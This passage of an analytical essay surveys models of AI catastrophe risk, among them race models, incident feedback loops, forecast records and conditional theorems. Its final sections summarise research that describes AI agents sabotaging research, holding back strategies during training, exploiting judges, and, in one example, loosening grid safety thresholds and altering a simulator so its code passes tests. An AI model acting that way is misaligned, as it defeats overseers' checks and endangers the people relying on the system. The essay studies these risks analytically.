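The last figure is a rough estimate from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). A limit on compute slows research directly, while a waiting period leaves researchers with only slightly worse models. But waiting periods apply to every new model, so their effects add up. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Its results are not an independent check on that model.

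These figures measure delay, and a short delay could still reduce risk. For example, Anthropic might use the six weeks to fix a serious security problem. Estimating that benefit would require a model of safety research like Gan's.

### Races between developers

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Race models instead represent how developers' decisions affect one another. An early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level.

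A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − d. This would be worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The other team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

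s ≤ d/e.

If the lead, d, is at least as large as the enmity, e, the leader can be completely safe. Otherwise, a safety level above d/e would give the other team an incentive to overtake.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity | Highest safety level without being overtaken | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

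The last row shows that a safety policy can increase risk. With enmity at 0.5, a rule that slows only the leader and cuts its advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 doubles the risk. A model with a fixed probability of disaster can't represent this, because the rule raises the risk by changing what both teams choose to do.

More information can also increase the risk, because teams take less care when they know the race is close. Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is 1. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk is 50 percent. If both skills are public, the average lead is one third, so the average risk is 67 percent even if the leader is always as safe as it can be without being overtaken.

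*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with a single finish and no passage of time. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another, so winning one round may be worth less than the model assumes. In Gan's 2026 models, a race develops over months, and slowing only the leader can backfire there too.

Agent-based models simulate many decision-makers who follow simple rules. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used such rules in 1978 to study how riots spread, and they can also describe AI labs. Suppose the first of ten labs cuts corners on safety whatever the others do, the second does so if at least one other lab does, the third if at least two do, and so on. All ten end up cutting corners. If the second lab instead does so only when at least two others do, only the first cuts corners, even though the labs' average willingness has barely changed.

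The order of events matters too. If a temporary funding crisis pushes that second lab into cutting corners, the third follows, then the fourth, until all ten are doing it. They continue after the crisis ends because each lab now sees nine others cutting corners. If the third lab had adopted a binding safety rule before the crisis, only the first two labs would have cut corners. If it adopts the rule after the crisis, all ten labs will already be cutting corners, and the others, except the first, which never stops, will stop only one at a time, starting with the tenth.

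### Feedback between incidents and safeguards

System-dynamics models represent quantities that build up over time, such as installed computing power, and the feedback loops that change them. Epoch AI's GATE model uses similar loops to study the economy, with investment paying for more computation, which makes AI more capable and lets it automate more work. GATE does not estimate the risk of catastrophe, but the same approach can show how learning from accidents affects safety.

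Suppose the amount of work people give to AI grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, and each reported incident leads to fixes that cut the error rate by 2 percent. Let A be the number of incidents per year and f the share that people report. Then A changes at the rate

dA/dt = A × (0.4 − 0.02fA).

If people report every incident, the number settles at 20 a year. When there are fewer than 20, the work grows faster than the error rate falls, so incidents increase. When there are more, fixes lower the error rate faster than the work grows, so incidents decrease.

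A one-time safety measure that halves the error rate cuts incidents from 20 to 10 a year at first. But people then have fewer incidents to learn from, and after five years the number is back up to 17.6 a year. The measure still prevents about 35 incidents in total. If people learned at a fixed rate regardless of incidents, it would halve the number of incidents permanently.

Now suppose companies start fixing half of the incidents without reporting them or learning from them. Reported incidents eventually return to 20 a year, so someone who saw only the reports would see no lasting change, but the true number is now 40. If one incident in 1,000 causes a catastrophe, the risk over a decade at this level is 33 percent, compared with 18 percent when companies report everything.

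Delays in learning can also change the outcome. If fixes respond to the number of incidents some years earlier, a short delay makes the number rise and fall before settling at 20. If the delay is longer than about 3.9 years, the number never settles. Incidents rise while fixes are still based on an earlier period with fewer incidents, then fall well below 20 once fixes are based on the higher numbers.

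All the numbers in this example are made up. The direction of the feedback is also uncertain, since a serious incident might lead companies to hide problems instead of fixing them. A model like this is useful for showing which quantities to measure, such as how many incidents go unreported and how long fixes take.

### More detail with little data

Each feedback loop adds parameters that modelers have to estimate. The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Epoch AI similarly warns that GATE is more useful for identifying broad patterns than for making precise predictions. When a result looks surprising, Epoch AI recommends making small changes to the parameters to check whether a numerical error caused it.

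One wrong parameter can make a forecast inaccurate even when the model's other estimates are good. A comment on the forum post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's and Tom Davidson's earlier forecasting models. Both models were fairly accurate about spending on AI and the price of computation, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year when the actual figure was 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. With updated data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

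This record gives some support to detailed models. Modelers could identify the wrong input, replace it and keep the rest, which is harder with a forecast based on intuition. But a corrected model's fit to past data is weak evidence that it will predict later events, especially if several versions can fit the same data.

AI development has only one history, so a model of it can't be checked against thousands of outcomes, as a weather model can. A surprise may mean either that an unlikely event occurred or that the model was wrong. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in a model that gives an event a 4 percent chance, and the only alternative gives it a 40 percent chance. If the event happens, their confidence in the model should fall to 47 percent. The November surprise should similarly lower the confidence of anyone who thinks another model would have made METR's result much more likely,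 though they still wouldn't know from the surprise alone which part of the old model to change.

### What past forecasts can test

Forecasters can still check the parts of a simulation that concern the near future. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things the leaders said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

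Todd also scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many people accused him of believing company leaders' hype. His main claim, that the methods then driving progress would keep working through 2028, has held up so far. But his trend-based estimates of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low.

The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction on many measures. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. In November, however, the group estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can therefore be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, which a single score would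 hide.

Todd's comparison is good evidence that many forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. It is weaker evidence about which forecasters will be most accurate in the future, because the forecasts all covered the same 18 months of rapid progress. If a chip shortage had slowed AI during that period, the forecasters who expected the fastest progress would have been the least accurate. The results also can't show whether anyone's P(doom) is accurate, since faster progress is consistent with both a low and a high chance of catastrophe.

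Forecasts of how people will respond have a worse record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* and finds that its technical predictions held up much better than its political and cultural ones. Kokotajlo correctly expected chatbots to develop into agents, for example. But an estimate of risk also depends on laws, international agreements and companies' decisions to slow down, and the methods that work for technical trends may not work for these. Anthropic announced its training delay less than three weeks after the AI Futures Project published forecasts that assumed no substantial slowdown. The delay was probably too short to affect those forecasts much, but a long international pause would make them obsolete.

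## What a conditional model can show about a real system

A correct derivation applies to a real system only if that system meets all the conditions at once. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assumed that nobody would substantially slow AI development, and the theorem about unlimited trials assumes that nobody ever ends it. Checking every step of a proof by computer doesn't show whether people will keep using AI in the same way forever.

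### How likely the conditions are together

Suppose a model shows that catastrophe is certain under four conditions, like those in the simple argument for inevitable failure, and someone gives each condition an 80 percent chance of being true. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. Otherwise it could be anywhere from 20 percent, if no two conditions are ever false at once and so each is false in a different 20 percent of cases, to 80 percent, if the conditions are always true or false together.

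In the argument for inevitable failure, some conditions would probably fail together. For example, a government ban on dangerous AI systems would be a response to the risk and would also end the trials. This overlap raises the joint probability that all the conditions hold. But a high error rate causes more incidents, which make a response more likely. The error rate is therefore less likely to stay high while nobody responds, which lowers the joint probability.

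The joint probability is also not the probability of catastrophe, because a catastrophe could happen when some of the conditions are false. If C stands for catastrophe and A for all the conditions being true, then

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A).

If the risk is 10 percent when at least one condition is false, the total risk is 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.59, or 47 percent. Joint probabilities of 20 and 80 percent give totals of 28 and 82 percent. The climber argument works only if failure is close to certain, so it requires confidence well above 80 percent in each condition.

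Evidence for one condition may not support the others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces a path from a dangerous AI system through wider damage and failed intervention to a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link needs its own support. A test in which a model escapes its sandbox is evidence about an early link, but it reveals little about whether scattered human populations could survive and rebuild. They also point out that control can still be adequate when AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to control them, since existing safeguards may have some margin.

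Real systems rarely meet a model's conditions exactly. *Introduction on Modeling*, a University of Basel course page, quotes the view that a model's conclusions can be approximately true because its assumptions are close enough to the truth. This often holds over a limited period. For example, if the yearly hazard is 0.9 percent instead of 1 percent, the risk over a century is about 60 percent instead of 63. The approximation can fail for claims about what happens eventually, as the example of a slowly shrinking hazard showed.

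### What unrealistic models can teach

Economists often learn from models that nobody considers realistic. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) asks how this is possible and examines two examples. One is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which only the owners know how good their cars are. Suppose the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

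People do buy used cars, so the result is false if taken literally. Sugden reads it as an extreme form of a tendency for bad cars to drive out good ones. The model isolates one cause of this tendency, because trade returns if buyers and sellers know equally little about each car.

The other example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a board of 64 squares. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbors are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition. Sharply separated areas tend to form, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbors are of the other kind. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result. The model shows how strong segregation could arise from mild preferences, but not that it arose this way in any particular city.

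Sugden finds three claims in each case: a pattern exists in the real world, a certain cause operates there, and the cause tends to produce the pattern. The formal model supports only the third. Akerlof, for example, gives no evidence that owners of nearly new cars know much more about them than buyers do. Hellman's revolver similarly isolates the effect of repetition but does not show how large the risk of nuclear war is.

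*Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms* compares three accounts of what such models do. The models might isolate the power of a single cause, explore concepts that later theories can use, or describe imaginary worlds from which people can draw conclusions about the real one. The paper argues that the last account captures important parts of scientific practice. In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden says that inferences from a model to reality are always inductive, and that they are stronger if the model describes a world that could have been real.

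In *Sugden on Economic Models*, Hoyningen-Huene calls this inference "putative" and says it depends on a significant similarity between the two worlds. That requirement is hard to meet for AI. Schelling started from a pattern people could already see and looked for a possible cause. Nobody has seen a permanent loss of control over AI, so modelers have to reason forward from the causes, and they need better evidence than Schelling did that those causes operate.

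Sugden also raises a problem with testing. Akerlof treats guarantees and brand names as ways of dealing with uncertainty about quality, so markets that don't resemble the model still count in its favor. Sugden admits that this looks like pseudoscience to anyone who thinks a theory should be refutable. AI risk models could have the same weakness if modelers treat incidents as evidence of the danger but credit safeguards whenever no incidents occur. Modelers can avoid this by predicting in advance how many incidents should occur with and without a safeguard.

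### Results that survive different assumptions

In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying a question with several models that simplify reality in different ways. A result they all share probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later described this "robustness analysis" in more detail. Modelers look for a shared result, identify the structure that produces it, and check how much the rest of the model can change before the result disappears.

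Weisberg's main example concerns pests and their predators. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is proportional to the pests' growth rate, and the average number of pests is proportional to the predators' death rate. Suppose a pesticide harms both, cutting the pests' growth rate from 0.5 to 0.4 a month and raising the predators' death rate from 0.2 to 0.3. The average number of predators then falls by 20 percent, and the average number of pests rises by 50 percent. The numbers change in a model that limits how many pests the land can support, but the pesticide still leads to more pests and fewer predators.

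The same method clarifies the argument that failure is inevitable. The models in which failure is certain differ in their error rates and in whether trials are independent, but in all of them the cumulative hazard grows without limit. Objecting only to independence or a constant error rate therefore does not refute the main argument.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected to Levins that agreement among false models need not be evidence of truth, because the models may share a mistake. A hundred models of AI risk could vary the error rate and the number of trials while all assuming that nobody responds to accidents. Their agreement would be no evidence for that assumption, so robustness analysis is most useful when the models differ on the points people dispute.

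### When the model may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines calculations that give a catastrophe a tiny probability. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument behind the calculation is sound. The argument could contain a mistaken theory, a bad model or a calculation error, and the chance of such a flaw may be much larger than the figure. Adjusting the model's parameters doesn't address this risk, because the model may have the wrong form or rest on a false theory.

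The test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability of this, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of less than 10^(−40). Suppose the argument for that figure has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the risk is one in a million if it is. The total risk is then about one in a billion, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw.

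These inputs are made up, and a flawed argument doesn't imply that disaster is likely, since the Earth would presumably survive even if the physics were wrong in most of the ways it could be. But no one can justify 10^(−40) as a final estimate unless they are almost perfectly sure of the argument. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion helps. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

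The same reasoning applies to probabilities close to 1, because a model that makes catastrophe almost certain makes survival extremely improbable. Yampolskiy's figure of 99.99 percent leaves a one in 10,000 chance of survival. Assuming humanity would have a 50 percent chance of survival if his argument were mistaken, the chance of a mistake can be at most one in 5,000 for his figure to hold. If that chance were 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe could be at most 95 percent.

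The strong optimist's figure of 0.01 percent in *AI Survival Stories* has the same problem in reverse. If the four-layer model has a 5 percent chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 10 percent in that case, the total risk is about 0.5 percent, or 50 times the original figure. Moderate estimates change much less. If a model gives 30 percent but has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and the risk is 50 percent in that case, the total risk is 32 percent.

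### An error rate that a system can tolerate

Developers can try to make a model's helpful conditions true instead of estimating whether its conditions hold. Guo's thesis similarly turns proofs of what AI can't do into design rules. A conditional result is more useful for this purpose than such a proof because each condition becomes a requirement that someone can test.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that a company could make for using an AI agent to do research. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and produces a paper. The company then resets the data center. The main danger the paper analyzes is sabotage, such as faked results. To discourage sabotage, the company trains the agent through debates in which AI systems challenge each other's claims and a simulated human judge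 picks the winner. This training continues while the agent is in use, to keep its error rate below a limit ε.

The argument can hold even though the agent will sometimes act badly, but only if successful sabotage takes at least Z bad actions and the agent cannot take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.1 percent and Z is 10. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. But if 0.1 percent is only an average across runs, one run in ten could contain ten bad actions and the others none. The limit therefore has to apply within each run, especially since Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent would choose its bad actions to do the most damage.

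The resets are just as important, because an agent that could pass plans from one run to the next could spread ten bad actions over ten runs. The number of bad actions needed could also fall as continued training makes the agent more capable.

If one bad action were enough for a catastrophe, the risk in a run of 1,000 independent actions would be 63 percent, and retraining afterward would come too late. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes can do only limited harm. They say the argument isn't strong even in those settings with current techniques. One gap is that a model could avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them, and nobody knows how to rule this out reliably. Human judges may also make systematic mistakes that the agent learns to exploit.

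### A fixed budget for endless changes

A developer can also keep the total risk finite by making the allowed error rate fall. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement. With a total budget δ, the test numbered k may have an error probability of

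δ/[k(k + 1)].

If δ is 5 percent, the allowances are 2.5 percent, 0.83 percent, 0.42 percent and so on. Their sum never exceeds 5 percent, however long the process continues. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so the bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. With a fixed allowance of 5 percent per test, by contrast, 100 independent tests of useless changes could have a 99.4 percent chance of letting at least one through.

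The stricter tests also reject more good changes. The table shows results for a change that improves the average score by 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. The third column comes from a calculation by Wu and colleagues that limits each test to 512 comparisons between the old and new versions. The last column uses their formula for a different test without that limit.

| Test number | Allowed error | Chance of accepting the change with up to 512 comparisons | Comparisons sufficient for a 90 percent chance |
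|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 24% | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.6% | about 3,700 |
| 40 | 0.003% | 1.0% | about 4,500 |

Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence in any one test can favor a change, the system eventually stops accepting changes. They can't say when, because their bound on the number of accepted changes is astronomically large for tests with 512 comparisons. The system can avoid stopping by collecting more evidence as it goes, and the last column suggests that the extra evidence needed grows slowly if the improvements stay the same size.

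In one experiment, a system that used only a quick initial check accepted at least one bad change in 76.5 percent of runs. The budgeted system accepted none in 2,000 runs, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. A fixed 5 percent allowance did equally well with fewer comparisons. In other simulations, the budget reduced errors further than the fixed allowance, but nearly all the errors it avoided were acceptances of changes that had no effect, and the system made fewer real improvements.

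The guarantee also covers only the chosen score, so a change could improve that score and still make the system more dangerous. The guarantee fails if the system can alter its own tests. A developer could set a similar budget for the risk of catastrophe, for example 1 percent over all future releases, but would find it much harder to enforce. It takes far more evidence to show that a disaster is rare enough than to show that a new version scores better than the old one. The tenth release would have an allowance of about 0.009 percent, and by the rule of three it would take about 33,000 trials without a catastrophe to support that. The hundredth would take about 3 million.

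### A theorem about catastrophe from fixed goals

Two recent theorems about AI seem to support opposite conclusions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a very capable agent causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed goal that rewards outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. In one example, an agent managing an electricity grid gets a higher reward for fewer outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. A less capable agent could not do this, so in this model the danger comes from the agent's competence.

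The theorem gives D/q as the minimum amount of information that designers must put into the goal to avoid catastrophe. D reflects how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and q is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. Designers need more information when q is small because they have to identify many safe outcomes in case most turn out to be unattainable.

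In a simple version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. If only one in a million is safe, and the designers want the agent to reach a safe one 99.9 percent of the time, D is about 20 bits. If q is one in a million, the goal then needs at least 20 million bits, or 2.5 megabytes, which is easy to supply. If q is one in a trillion, it needs at least 2.5 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a real coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, but they don't measure D or q. The theorem establishes how the requirement grows, but the claim that nobody could meet it depends on those estimates.

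The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about the others. A second version relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but still assumes the groups are independent. Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any goal that current methods of AI development produce. They acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and release a fixed model, which may not be maximizing any goal. Even if the goal is dangerous, it therefore takes further argument to show that the released product is.

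The proposed remedy within the model is to limit the agent's capabilities. With the right limit, even a goal that contains little information can provably produce better results than leaving the agent untrained.

### A theorem about learning safely by asking for help

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from a case in which trial and error is hopeless. An agent has to choose between two actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure, and can't tell which is which. The paper then adds a mentor the agent can ask for help, such as a human doctor supervising an AI surgeon. The agent asks when a situation is too different from those it has already asked about, and otherwise relies on what it has learned.

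The agent's survival probability is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, as in the basic model of repeated trials. Plaut and colleagues prove that as the planned number of steps grows, both the agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero. For longer tasks, the agent uses a stricter standard of what counts as familiar, which keeps its small errors from adding up.

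The shortfall measures the risk the agent adds to the mentor's, not the total risk. A mentor with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches the mentor does no better. The theorem shows that an agent can become nearly independent without adding much risk, but it does not show that the combined system is safe.

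The agent may also keep asking for help often for a long time. The share of steps on which it asks shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the share over a million steps is about 3 percent with one dimension and 53 percent with ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

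The theorems are compatible because they have different conditions. Marklund's agent receives its goal once and then pursues it with full knowledge of its environment, while Plaut's agent keeps receiving guidance and learns to imitate its mentor. Together they support continued human input over a goal fixed in advance. But an agent can't easily find a cure for cancer by imitating mentors who don't know one, and Marklund and colleagues expect developers to reward outcomes for tasks like this. They suggest letting the agent's goal change as people see what it does, but don't establish when this would prevent a catastrophe.
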